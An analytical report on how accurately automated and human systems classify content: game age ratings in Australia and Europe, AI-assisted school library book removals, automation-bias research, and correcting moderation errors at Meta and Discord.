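The table doesn't prove that Amazon's tool is the most accurate and IARC's the least. The Board thoroughly checked only 22 Amazon decisions, about one in 180, and it made such checks where it already suspected a mistake or had some other reason for concern. The accredited classifiers had their age ratings changed more often than the three video tools did, but for the same reason, this doesn't prove that people rate films less accurately than software does.

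### Why 83% is not an error rate

The officials who check IARC ratings take part in a worldwide monitoring programme that targets likely problem areas, including first-person shooters, blood and gore, and simulated gambling. Complaints and media attention can also prompt a check. The Board acknowledges that this approach leads to more changed decisions than random selection would, and considers it better protection for the public. It is a sensible use of limited staff, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the tool is wrong overall.

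Suppose 8,000 of 400,000 games contain shooting, gore or gambling, and a tool wrongly rates 80% of those games and 3% of the others. Officials who check only games with such content will revoke 80% of the ratings they see, although the tool's error rate across all 400,000 games is about 4.5%.

From these figures, the IARC tool's error rate could be anywhere from about 1% (3,841 of 394,619), if every unchecked rating was right, to above 99%, if every unchecked rating was wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the checks alone don't rule them out.

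Targeting may not explain the whole 83%, though. The Board's own members carried out 84 of the 4,621 checks, nearly all connected with certificates for selling games on physical media. Nobody seems to have chosen these games for violent content, yet the Board revoked 66 of the 84 ratings, or 79%. Games sold on physical media are a small and unusual group, so this isn't an error rate for phone apps either. But it suggests that the Board and the questionnaire disagree about quite ordinary games, at least over the wording of the advice.

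In 2023–24, officials revoked 73% of the IARC ratings they checked, so the rate rose by ten points in a year. The rise is weak evidence that the tool became less accurate, because officials may have become better at finding its mistakes. New rules also took effect in September 2024, requiring at least an M rating for games with paid loot boxes (purchases with random contents) and R 18+ for simulated gambling. The number of games that the tool rated R 18+ nearly quadrupled, from 1,944 to 7,501. Some developers could have misunderstood the new questions, which would have led to more revocations without any fault in the software.

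### What a random sample of 1,000 would show

An *audit* can measure the error rate if the checker picks decisions at random, so that every decision has the same chance of selection. Let *n* be the number of decisions in the sample and *p* the share of them that turn out to be wrong. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when *p* is one half, where *n* = 1,000 gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. If 5% of the sampled ratings are wrong, the margin is only 1.4 points. For the IARC tool, that would mean between about 14,000 and 25,000 games had the wrong rating or advice, with a best estimate just under 20,000.

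The formula for the margin of error doesn't include the total number of decisions. When the sample is a large part of the total, the estimate is slightly more precise. A sample of 1,000 would have a margin of at most 2.3 points for the 2,237 Netflix ratings, and at most 3.1 points for either the 394,619 IARC ratings or ten million decisions. A regulator therefore can't plausibly say that a system is too big for anyone to measure its accuracy.

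Cost isn't much of an excuse either, because officials already check more than 4,600 IARC ratings a year. They could pick 1,000 of those at random and use the remaining checks for shooters and casino games. The small samples for the video tools are a bigger problem. Even if the Board had chosen its 22 Amazon decisions at random, the margin of error around the 32% would have been about 19 percentage points.

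A random sample is poor at finding rare mistakes, even serious ones. If one rating in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, about 39 games in the IARC total are affected, but a sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 90% of the time. The same sample would contain only one or two of the 605 refusals. Since a refusal is the most severe outcome and there are so few, officials could check every one.

Auditors should also rate each game before they see the tool's answer. Otherwise, the audit may measure how readily they agree with the tool. They should report wrong ages separately from wrong advice, because readers can't tell from the 83% alone how many children saw something they shouldn't have.

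This measurement will matter more if Australia automates further. In a submission to a government review, the Classification Board (2026) supported wider use of automated tools in principle, if someone monitors their quality, but opposed making self-classification the default. It also opposed publishing details of individual decisions by default, saying that interested parties can generally get them on request. The Board has an interest in keeping its role, but its worry about uneven standards is an old one, and its *Classification 25–26 corporate plan on a page* lists inconsistent industry self-classification among its key risks. A published error rate from a random sample would let outsiders judge whether that worry is justified.

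### Mason City: nineteen yes answers

Schools that have used AI to review their library books have had no such system. The best-known early case is from Mason City, Iowa, in the summer of 2023. A new state law required school library materials to be "age-appropriate" and excluded anything with a description or visual depiction of a sex act. The district had never removed a library book, and its administrators thought they had no time to read the ones that might violate the law before term began, according to *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023).

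The assistant superintendent took a list of about 50 books often banned elsewhere in the country and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description of a sex act. ChatGPT answered yes for 19, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, and the district removed all 19. ChatGPT had been given only the titles. When Education Week's staff later asked it about the banned titles, some of its answers included advice to read reviews or consult educators first.

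Superintendent Pat Hamilton checked the 19 titles ChatGPT had flagged against BookLooks, a website where parents review books. This could have revealed a wrongly flagged book, though a site devoted to finding objectionable passages is more likely to support a flag than contradict it. The check could not have revealed mistakes among the roughly 30 titles ChatGPT had cleared, because it did not include them.

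Hamilton had the authority to reject any part of the list. The district also had a reconsideration committee. District policy required it to meet within two weeks of a formal objection and make a recommendation within five school days after that. Nobody had filed an objection, so the committee did not meet. Hamilton argued that the committee would have made no difference because the law barred the district from keeping a book with a sex act in it, whatever the committee thought of the book's value.

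He had a point about educational value, which the law did not take into account. But whether a novel describes a sex act is a question of fact, and a committee could have answered it by reading the book. There was some time to do this because the penalties for breaking the law did not begin until January 2024, but Hamilton worked to an earlier deadline, the start of the school year. He said he was protecting teachers, and it is hard to blame him for caution when the state had given districts no guidance.

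Chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, and one that has the full text of a book can now find the relevant page. That would make the description of the book much more reliable, but the committee would still be missing.

### Texas: when a flag becomes a verdict

Under SB 13, a 2025 Texas law, a single resident's challenge takes a book off the shelf. The law also requires school boards to approve every library purchase before it is made, which gives elected board members far more titles than they can read. *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025) quotes an Austin American-Statesman article reporting that the Pearland, Katy, Leander and New Braunfels districts use AI to look for books that may break the rules. Some have hired a Dallas company, Bookmarked, to do it.

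Supporters say that the software saves staff time. Rachael Welsh, a high school librarian, conceded to the newspaper that librarians can't read every title either, but said they have training and procedures that many board members lack. Texas librarians must, for instance, find at least two reviews in recognised journals before they buy a book. She fears that the software will end up replacing librarians' judgement.

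In November 2025 an elementary school librarian in New Braunfels wrote in an email that the product seemed to flag more each time staff ran it. The staff had agreed that an objectionable element should count only if it ran through the whole book, but as far as the librarian could tell, the software flagged any book that had such content at all. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* quotes the exchange from public records.

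The librarian had noticed that the software was doing only the first of the two steps in a content judgment, which was finding a passage. The district's rule then required someone to weigh that passage against the rest of the book. If staff are short of time and remove every flagged title, they skip the second step, even though the district's policy still requires it.

Board members also take much less personal risk by removing a flagged book than by keeping it. A member who keeps the book may have to explain the flag to an angry resident, and the record will show that the district had a warning. The company offers districts a "truly defensible process", which appeals to anyone who expects a complaint, but a better defense is for staff to be able to show why they disagreed with the software.

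New Braunfels has removed more than 1,400 books to comply with new state laws, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project, a group that campaigns against such removals. That figure covers removals for any reason, and nobody has published the share that began with an AI flag. The district had approved a contract of nearly $9,000 for the product and said it was still exploring it.

Activists outside the schools also use AI. BLOCKADE, a program that produces reports on books, sends a book's text to a commercial model with a list of about 300 words and a severity score for each. Its prompt defines educational inappropriateness as "content offensive to conservative values" and requires the model to omit any explanation. A committee that receives such a report can check its score only against the book.

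In Utah, a few local decisions like this can lead to a statewide ban. If three school districts, or two districts and five charter schools, remove a book under the state's sexual-content rule, every public school in the state must remove it too. The threshold seems meant to require separate opinions, but if three districts' committees all rely on the same outside review, they in effect provide only one. Brooke Stephens, who runs the review site Rated Books, has tried AI models on passages from challenged books and found that they tend to flag violations where she finds none.

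People have corrected some of these decisions. Jessica Horton, who runs a group that monitors challenges in her children's Utah district, told 404 Media that she had won several appeals where committees had relied on Rated Books reviews that took passages out of context. Rated Books says three humans take part in its reviews, so the mistakes may have been human, but either way a second look at the whole book changed the result.

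### Salford: a librarian with the expertise but no authority

In the British case, people chose which books to remove and used software to help justify the choice. In November 2025 the headteacher of a school in Greater Manchester objected to *Men Who Hate Women*, Laura Bates's book about online misogyny, which the librarian had bought for the oldest pupils after staff training on the subject. The librarian moved it to the staff library. According to her account in Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026), she later arrived at work to find gaps on the shelves, and the school closed the library as a temporary safeguarding measure.

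The school then asked her to go through the collection herself and remove books not written for children, books with upsetting themes and books that might be "inappropriate", a word nobody defined. She ended up removing biographies of Second World War airmen in the week after Remembrance Day.

The school's final list has 193 entries, or a little over 130 if each series counts once. It includes a graphic novel of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Michelle Obama's *Becoming* and the cricketer Andrew Flintoff's autobiography. The reasons, listed in a spreadsheet, included "mature romantic themes" for *Twilight* and possible sexual material, violence and substance misuse for Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Soul Music*. The School Libraries Group, a professional body, went through the list and replied that none of the reasons given for *Soul Music* was true.

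In a document that Index has seen, someone at the school acknowledged that AI had generated the categorisation but added, "I consider this classification to be broadly accurate." This is a weak sign-off. The description might be fair for the spreadsheet as a whole, but pupils borrow individual books, and the spreadsheet was wrong about at least some of them. Another school report conceded that several books had been removed because of assumptions about their themes.

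The Mill, a local news outlet, identified the school as the Lowry Academy in Salford in *Revealed*. The school told The Mill that it doesn't recognise the librarian's version of events and has not banned books. It said that after an audit, staff sorted the books into age categories and put them back, except for a very small number that were unsuitable even for older children. The Mill could not reach the librarian and pointed out gaps in the timeline. But the school's denial concerns where the books ended up, and Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026) quotes an email in which the school sent the librarian the list of books that its safeguarding lead had already removed.

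Several people could have overruled the list. The safeguarding lead drew it up and could have dropped titles from it. The headteacher could have rejected it. The school belongs to United Learning, the country's largest academy trust. The trust's own safeguarding lead saw examples of the removed books and said some would be "indefensible to parents". The person who knew the books best had no power to put any of them back, and arguing was dangerous for her because she was under investigation for having bought some of them.

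The school started a case against her for gross misconduct and reported her to Salford City Council on 9 December 2025 as a safeguarding risk. She had gone on sick leave with stress and then resigned, which ended the school's case but not the council's. Four people attended a hearing on 5 January 2026: two from the school, the council's chair and an administrator. The council upheld the allegation, finding that she had caused no direct harm but had failed to follow safeguarding procedures. The chair of the School Libraries Group told Index that the finding would stop her from ever working in a school again.

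The council's meeting was the only outside check, and it examined the librarian's conduct instead of the list. Those present discussed a few titles, but nobody mentioned how many books had been removed. The law does not require schools in England to have a library, and there is no statutory guidance on what one should contain, so an outsider had no obvious rule to apply. Salford Now's *The Lowry Academy* (2026) reports that the local MP, Yasmin Qureshi, asked the education secretary what powers the government had to investigate. The school could quickly reshelve a wrongly removed book, but it can't so easily restore the librarian's career.

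### Do people correct a machine or defer to it?

In all of these schools, people had reasons other than trust in software to accept the list, such as a frightening law or a headteacher's opinion. Experiments can separate the effect of the machine's advice from such pressure. Psychologists call the tendency to accept wrong automated advice *automation bias*.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the right assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. The radiologists were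 working in their own field, so a school administrator reviewing a spreadsheet of unfamiliar novels would probably do no better.

Sometimes people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One task, spotting fake hotel reviews, is close to moderation. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The AI's help made people much more accurate, but letting the AI decide alone would have given the most accurate results on this task.

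In a bird identification task from the same analysis, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Generally, combining the two tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when they were worse. People who know a subject well are probably also better at telling when the machine is wrong.

A little arithmetic shows why this happens. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

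e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s.

A reviewer who corrects 60% of a machine's errors and overturns 4% of its correct decisions will cut an error rate of 20% to about 11%. If the machine is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 5.8%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn. As AI systems improve, reviewers have to become more selective to be useful. However, some errors do more harm than others, and it may be worth accepting a few more trivial ones to prevent a single wrongful erasure of an account.

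How reviewers see the AI's advice also matters. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to swap ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made people think before accepting the advice, for example by having them decide first and see the AI's answer afterwards. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI simply gave an explanation with its answer, but they tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A company that chooses its review software by asking moderators what they like may therefore pick software that does less to stop them from following wrong advice.

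*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, reports a similar result for fact-checking. People relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was better judged when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Combining human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was also gave better results than using either alone. For a library, this would mean giving the committee the passages the software found, with the pages around them, but without the verdict "remove".

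Large platforms have too many posts for anyone to weigh each one this way. Vivian Lai and colleagues tested an alternative in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), an experiment in which people wrote rules for the kinds of online comment a model could be trusted to moderate by itself. This showed promise for improving the model's results, and it uses human judgement once for a whole class of cases. But people must be able to say in advance where the model is reliable, which is harder for sarcastic comments than for spam.

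Volunteers in these experiments could disagree with an AI about, for example, a hotel review without risking their jobs, whereas the librarian in Salford was already facing dismissal when she defended her books. An institution that wants real overrides has to protect the people who make them and should be able to say whose decision stands when a specialist and a manager disagree.

An institution can also test whether its reviewers are checking decisions or just approving them. It can mix 100 decisions it knows to be wrong, and some it knows to be right, into their normal work without telling them which is which. If the reviewers approve 80 of the wrong ones, they are catching only a fifth of those errors.

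## Correcting the rule as well as the single decision

A reviewer who spots a wrongful removal normally restores one post. That is enough for a one-off mistake, but software may have removed a thousand copies of the same picture for the same reason. An *item correction* corrects one post, rating or account. A *batch correction* corrects everything the same mistake affected, including cases nobody appealed. A *cause correction* changes whatever produced the mistake, such as a rule, an entry in a matching bank or faulty code.

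Suppose a moderator adds a harmless picture to a matching bank, and the platform then removes 50 copies a day. One user in 50 appeals, and every appeal succeeds. After 30 days the platform has removed 1,500 copies and restored 30. Everyone who appealed has their post back, but 1,470 posts are still missing. Deleting the bank entry would stop new removals but wouldn't bring those posts back, so the platform also has to restore them in a batch.

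A badly drawn guideline can do more damage than one wrong film rating, because the rating affects a single film, while examiners apply the guideline to every film it covers.

### A cartoon of the Colombian police

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It reworked the crest of the national police to show three officers beating a person on the ground, with the motto "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the comment 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a matching bank for criminal organisations. Meta requires two reviewers to agree on each entry in such banks, but this had not prevented the mistake. When the user appealed, Meta kept the comment down under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. It later accepted that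 the cartoon broke neither rule.

Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. An automatic alert had reached Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but nobody had rechecked the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after that, when it also reversed all the remaining removals and cancelled the resulting strikes and account restrictions.

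Here the reversal rate is evidence about the removals nobody appealed, because every case involved the same image. Reviewers cleared the cartoon 210 times, so they would very probably have cleared most of the other copies too.

The 210 users who won their appeals got their posts back and had no reason to go further. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost, so Meta corrected the bank only because a reviewer had also decided an appeal wrongly. Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but did not let the Board publish the number, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If one user in 50 appealed, as in the example above, Meta would have removed nearly 11,000 copies.

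The Board asked Meta to recheck entries that attract many successful appeals, to limit the time a wrong entry can stay in a bank, and to publish error rates for each policy. Meta's answers, last updated in June 2023, are in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. Some of its teams already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals if they are a reasonable share of the total, and Meta expected more teams to adopt it. Staff move harmless images to "ignore" banks, which protect them from later removal. Meta pulls heavily appealed entries from some established banks within 48 hours for a possible recheck, but it declined to set one deadline for every bank.

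Meta also refused to publish the error rates. It argued that matching is one part of a larger system, and that a later step may fix an earlier error. That is true of the system as a whole, but in the Colombian case the later step was the appeal, which corrected the decisions on 210 copies and left the entry in place. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how often this still happens.

### How many successful appeals should trigger a check?

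A platform could recheck an entry as soon as users win three of the first five appeals against it. Suppose reviewers, deciding independently, uphold an appeal 90% of the time when the entry is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. The rule would flag 99% of the wrong entries that attract five appeals, and just under 1% of the right ones. On these assumptions, Meta would very likely have rechecked the cartoon after five appeals instead of 215.

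False alarms do little harm if the trigger only starts a review. The platform can also pause the entry during the review, except for material such as suspected intimate images.

The threshold doesn't catch a wrong entry for an image that few people post. If one user in 50 appeals, the fifth appeal comes after about 250 removals, and many wrong entries will never cause that many. Random checks of the bank would find some of these entries.

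Matching banks can also lack entries they should have. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes two sexual images, made or altered with AI, that resembled public figures. Meta banked the image of the American woman because of media reports. It did not bank the image of the Indian woman, whose case the media had not covered, until the Board asked why it hadn't. When someone wins a complaint about a post the platform left up, the platform should therefore look for copies to remove, just as it should look for copies to restore after a wrongful removal. Otherwise the victim has to find and report each copy herself.

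### Discord: a fault in the code

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May. GMX quotes its technology chief as saying that about 200 of the bans were for pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventories from the game Minecraft, and about 8,000 were for other harmless images. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that Discord counted the 200 in addition to the 8,200, so the total may be slightly higher.

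Discord compares uploads with known harmful material. Because similar-looking images can produce false matches, a member of staff is supposed to review each match before the company acts, and the user only loses the ability to upload in the meantime. A bug banned the account instead. The same bug stopped the ban from lifting automatically, so the account apparently stayed banned even after a reviewer correctly cleared the flagged image, which showed a chessboard.

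People harmed by a software fault can be easier to identify than people harmed by a bad judgement. Discord could find the bans its bug had imposed by searching its records, without having to judge 8,200 pictures again. Yet the fault ran for weeks, and Discord explained it publicly only after a wave of complaints about grids. A daily count of accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned should have exposed the fault in May.

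Discord announced that it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central points out that users disputed this in a note attached to the company's post on X. Discord could help settle the matter by publishing how many accounts it had identified and restored, and by giving anyone still banned a way to ask whether the bug was responsible.

### Balatro: an appeal that changed the rule

Nobody misread the rule in the case of *Balatro*, a card game in which players score points with poker hands and jokers that change the scoring. The game involves no real gambling. Its PEGI rating rose from 3 to 18 shortly after its release in February 2024. *Balatro's PEGI 18 rating in Europe has been changed following appeal* reports that the publisher said the reason was "prominent gambling imagery" and material that taught players about gambling. Theriault (2026) recalls in *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile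 Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe* that the game had to come off Nintendo's European online shop while its rating changed.

In 2020 PEGI decided that any new game that encouraged or taught casino-style gambling would automatically get an 18, though some older games with simulated gambling have a 12 or a 16. The British raters, quoted by GAMINGbible, explained that betting as part of a story did not count. A game had to glamorise gambling or teach it, for example by showing players how to play a card game that people usually play for money. *Balatro* explains the hands of poker, so it got an 18.

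An earlier challenge to the same rule had failed. In 2022 the publisher of the text adventures *80 Days* and *Overboard!* argued that the rule did not apply to them because of the context of the gambling. According to PEGI's list of past cases, the complaints board disagreed because the player essentially learned the rules of a casino game. A year earlier, in a dispute over an execution scene in *Ruined King*, the board had decided that context was not a factor in applying any criterion.

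In February 2025 the board decided two more appeals, one from Fireshine Games, which publishes the boxed edition of *Balatro*, and one from Fangamer, which publishes *Luck Be a Landlord*, a game built around a slot machine. It lowered both games' ratings from 18 to 12. Kerr (2025) reports in *Balatro's contentious PEGI 18 rating has been amended* that the board accepted that *Balatro* explains poker hands but found "mitigating fantastical elements", and that PEGI said *Luck Be a Landlord* taught "no specific transferable gambling skills". Steininger reports that the German rating body had given *Balatro* a 12, with a note about its gambling theme, in April 2024, ten months before the board's decision.

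These rulings are hard to reconcile with the one in 2022. Fantastical elements closely resemble context, and poker hands are as real as the rules of any casino game. The best distinction is probably that someone who has learned *Balatro* still can't bet with much skill at a poker table, whereas someone who has learned a casino game inside a story can go and play it. If PEGI accepts that distinction, it should have someone check which side of it *80 Days* and *Overboard!* fall on, even though their publisher has already lost.

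PEGI sends every complaints decision to its group of experts, so that the same mistake "cannot occur a second time". Its appeal procedure thus includes a step to correct the cause of an error, which few platforms promise. The procedure isn't foolproof. Scrabble games received lower ratings on appeal in both 2007 and 2009, though it is unclear from PEGI's list whether the problem was the same. After the 2025 appeals, PEGI promised finer gambling criteria that would allow a rating of 12 as well as 18, with 18 kept for games that simulate those played in casinos and betting halls.

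The new criteria seem to exist. When PEGI announced a wider reform in March 2026, the law firm Reed Smith (2026) could find no formal publication of the criteria and wondered whether the reform was meant to replace them. But in June, PEGI told a meeting of child safety specialists that the gambling criteria had "just had a complete overhaul", according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). The meeting notes do not give the new wording. Theriault adds that re-released Pokémon games with a slot-machine arcade were rated 12 in February 2026. That rating could reflect the finer approach, but an older PEGI exemption also lets unchanged re-releases keep their original rating. Unless PEGI publishes the criteria, developers of future poker games will have to guess what they are.

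The March reform mainly deals with how games make money and keep people playing. Since June 2026, a new game that sells *paid random items*, such as loot boxes or card packs with unknown contents, is rated at least 16. *Balatro*'s developer, who goes by LocalThunk, had complained that games with real gambling mechanics for children were rated 3 while his was rated 18. The rule on random items corrects the first problem, and the gambling criteria correct the second.

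### Running old decisions through a new rule

When PEGI tightened its gambling rule in 2020, it left existing ratings alone. PEGI told Nintendo Life (2021) that an old game would move to 18 only if the publisher re-released it with changes. So two games with the same slot machines could carry different ratings because one was rated before the rule changed.

This time PEGI revisited past decisions, and in October 2026 its British administrator began raising the ratings of existing digital-only games with paid random items from 3, 7 or 12 to 16. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) lists *Pokémon Go*, *Mario Kart Tour* and *Zenless Zone Zero* among the games affected. According to 焦生肉's *「ガチャ」入りゲームは16歳以上対象に…！欧州PEGI、既存作品も順次更新* (2026), the aim was to stop ratings from becoming inconsistent over time.

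The rerun was possible because PEGI had already recorded which games sold random items, so it only had to apply a new rule to those records. The reform also raises the rating of games that punish players for staying away, but PEGI's database has no record of that feature in older games, so nobody could search for them. Any institution that may want to rerun its decisions should store what its reviewers found as well as what they decided.

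Such records can have gaps. In 2023 PEGI fined the publishers of *Diablo Immortal* and *Hunt: Showdown* €5,000 each for not disclosing paid random items. A search of the database for games with such items would have missed both until someone noticed the omission.

PEGI also chose not to re-rate some older games. Kicevski (2026) points out in *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16* that *FC 27* is rated 16 while *FC 25* is still rated 3, although PEGI lists paid random items for both. PEGI reasons that a game on disc has a natural life, so there is little point in re-rating an old football game when a new one is about to replace it. This saves work but misleads parents who buy the older game second-hand.

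Publishers had reason to be surprised, because Reed Smith had told its clients in the spring that existing games would keep their ratings unless a content update justified a change. By June, PEGI (2026) was presenting a timetable for reclassifying them. Petryszyn (2026) reports in *Koniec z PEGI 3 dla gier z lootboxami. Europejski system zaostrza zasady* that PEGI's British administrator acknowledged that many labels would change in a short time and directed publishers with concerns to PEGI's help desk. Changing many ratings at once can produce many errors, so publishers need a quick way to object, especially in countries where the ratings have legal force.

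### Editing a language model's instructions

A platform that moderates with a large language model can change a rule by rewriting a sentence. After the Colombian appeals, for instance, it might add that drawings criticising police violence are allowed. The new wording applies from the next post, and the platform can rerun the model on everything it removed under the old wording, as long as it still has the posts.

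A sentence written for one case also affects others. "Cartoons are allowed" would have kept the Colombian comment online, but it would also protect a cartoon that threatens a named journalist. Suppose a platform has removed 100,000 posts under a rule, 5,000 of them wrongly. Suppose also that new wording would restore 3,000 of the wrongful removals, along with 2% of the 95,000 rightful ones, or 1,900 posts. Nearly four in ten of the restored posts would be posts the platform was right to remove. A company that tested the wording only on appeals that users had won would see the improvement but not these mistaken restorations.

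It should instead compare the two wordings on a random sample of all past decisions, including posts it left up, and have people read the cases where the answers differ. Each carefully decided appeal can join a permanent set of test cases for later edits. The set would also help detect unintended changes, such as those that follow a model update.

Meta's experience shows that how a rule is changed matters. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed content from the region. According to the Oversight Board's paper on automation, the change made Meta less likely to miss violations but also led it to remove a great deal of legitimate material. That material included a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital, and the system rejected the user's appeal without human review.

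Meta was more careful with an earlier change. After a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post from Instagram, the company improved how its systems read text and other signs of context. In 30 days in early 2023, the improved systems sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. We don't know how many the reviewers left up. But because the change only sent doubtful posts to a person, a flaw in it would have taken some staff time and let through little harmful content.

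### Which cases are alike?

Identical images can require different decisions. If the woman with the street attack clip wins her appeal because of her caption, the platform should not restore a copy whose caption celebrates the attacker. In the Colombian cartoon case, by contrast, the image itself broke no rule. A reviewer who reverses a decision should therefore record whether the reason lies in the image, the caption, the account or the rule. If it lies in the image, the platform can restore every copy that has no other violation. If it lies in the caption, software can find the other copies, but a person or program has to read the caption on each one.

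Games are harder to group, since fingerprinting cannot detect "fantastical elements". PEGI could search its questionnaires for every game that got an 18 for teaching gambling, but an examiner would still have to look at each one. In February 2025, PEGI re-rated only the two games whose publishers had appealed. A small developer with a similar game may not have known about the argument. PEGI could have written to every publisher in the same position with little effort.

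A wide search for similar mistakes finds more people who were wrongly penalized, but it also leads the platform to restore more material that deserved removal. How wide the search should be depends on the penalty. For advisory ratings and ordinary posts, a platform can correct all the similar decisions at once and deal with the exceptions later. For accounts closed over threats or child abuse, it should check each case before reversing the decision.

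### Repairing the consequences

Restoring the post may leave the consequences of its removal in place. If a platform closes accounts at five strikes and one of the five came from a wrong bank entry, the account should have had four and stayed open. The company has to recalculate every penalty that depended on the mistake, as Meta did in part when it cancelled the strikes over the cartoon. It should also tell the people affected, because someone who has three strikes but believes she has four may keep quiet.

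Some losses cannot be repaired. *Balatro* could not recover the sales it missed while it was off Nintendo's shop, and boxed copies had already been printed with an 18 on the cover. A platform that has erased the posts can still remove the strikes and write to the owners, some of whom will have their own copies. A company deciding how long to keep removed content should therefore allow for both appeals and the time it usually takes to discover a bad bank entry.

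A platform should also treat old posts differently depending on whether it is relaxing a rule or tightening one. If it decides that a kind of post was harmless all along, it should restore the posts it removed and cancel the penalties. If it decides that a kind of post is harmful after all, it may have good reason to take down old examples, as PEGI had for raising old ratings. But it should not give strikes to the people who posted them, because they followed the rules at the time.

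## Reviewer drift: when the same rule is applied differently over time

*Reviewer drift* is a change over time in how a person, board or model applies the same rule to the same content. For example, an examiner who has watched violent films for ten years may begin to give a 15 to fights that once got an 18, although the guidelines haven't changed. Drift can happen without any announcement. By contrast, when PEGI raised its old ratings for games with loot boxes, it announced a new rule and a timetable.

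Appeals rarely expose drift. A distributor whose film got an 18 can argue that it deserves a 15, but usually can't show that the board would have given it a 15 five years ago. Both ratings may be fair readings of the guidelines.

Yearly figures alone can't show whether reviewers have drifted, because several other things can look like drift. Reviewers disagree with one another, and with their own earlier decisions, on close cases. The Australian panels that split over footage of killings were not drifting, since their members disagreed about the same clip on the same day. Over many cases, such random disagreement roughly cancels out, while drift shifts decisions in one direction. A deliberate rule change also shifts decisions in one direction, but it can be traced to a specific date and author.

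Rating figures can also change because the mix of content changes. In 2023–24 the IARC questionnaire tool gave a PG to 131,939 games in Australia, up from 26,107 the year before. The Classification Board linked the increase to the launch of the Fortnite storefront, which brought in many games for younger players. Suppose a tenth of the films sent to a board are violent, and the board restricts half of those and 2% of the rest. It then restricts 6.8% of all films. If the violent share doubles, the figure rises to 11.6%, even though the board treats each kind of film as before.

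Drift is hardest to distinguish from a change in public standards, because some rules require reviewers to follow those standards. Australian law requires the Board to consider the standards "generally accepted by reasonable adults". If reasonable adults grow more relaxed about swearing, a board applies the law correctly by relaxing with them, but it is drifting if it relaxes when they haven't. The ratings would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes separate evidence about the public.

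### Australia's 286% rise in adult ratings

The IARC tool's adult ratings in Australia look at first like a dramatic case of drift.

| Year | Games rated by the tool | Rated R 18+ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 300,596 | 2,294 | 0.76% |
| 2023–24 | 387,560 | 1,944 | 0.50% |
| 2024–25 | 394,619 | 7,501 | 1.90% |

The tool issued 5,557 more R 18+ ratings in 2024–25 than in the year before, a rise of 286%. Growth in the number of games accounts for only about 35 of the additional ratings. The rise did not continue an earlier trend, since the number had fallen by 15% the previous year.

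The rules on simulated gambling and loot boxes that took effect on 22 September 2024 explain the jump much better. For example, Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions* lists *Colorful Sudoku* in June 2024 with an M and the advice "Simulated Gambling". *Poker Copperknob Goo*, listed in April 2025, and *Crazy Time Bet*, listed in June 2025, both got an R 18+ with the same advice.

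The rules covered only the last 282 days of the financial year. If the tool kept issuing adult ratings at the 2023–24 pace until the rules began, it issued about 440 before that date and about 7,060 afterwards, a jump from five a day to 25. It also issued 15,589 more M ratings and 17,030 fewer PG ratings than the year before, which is consistent with games with loot boxes no longer being able to get a PG.

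The rules could therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but the yearly totals can't confirm this because they combine R 18+ ratings given for different reasons. On one day in July 2025, for example, Australian Classification listed an R 18+ for simulated gambling in *Squat Life* and another for high-impact violence in a demo of *Nioh 3*. Someone with the whole register could count the R 18+ ratings for violence, sex and drugs before and after 22 September. If those counts held steady while gambling ratings rose sharply, reviewer drift would not be needed to explain the rise.

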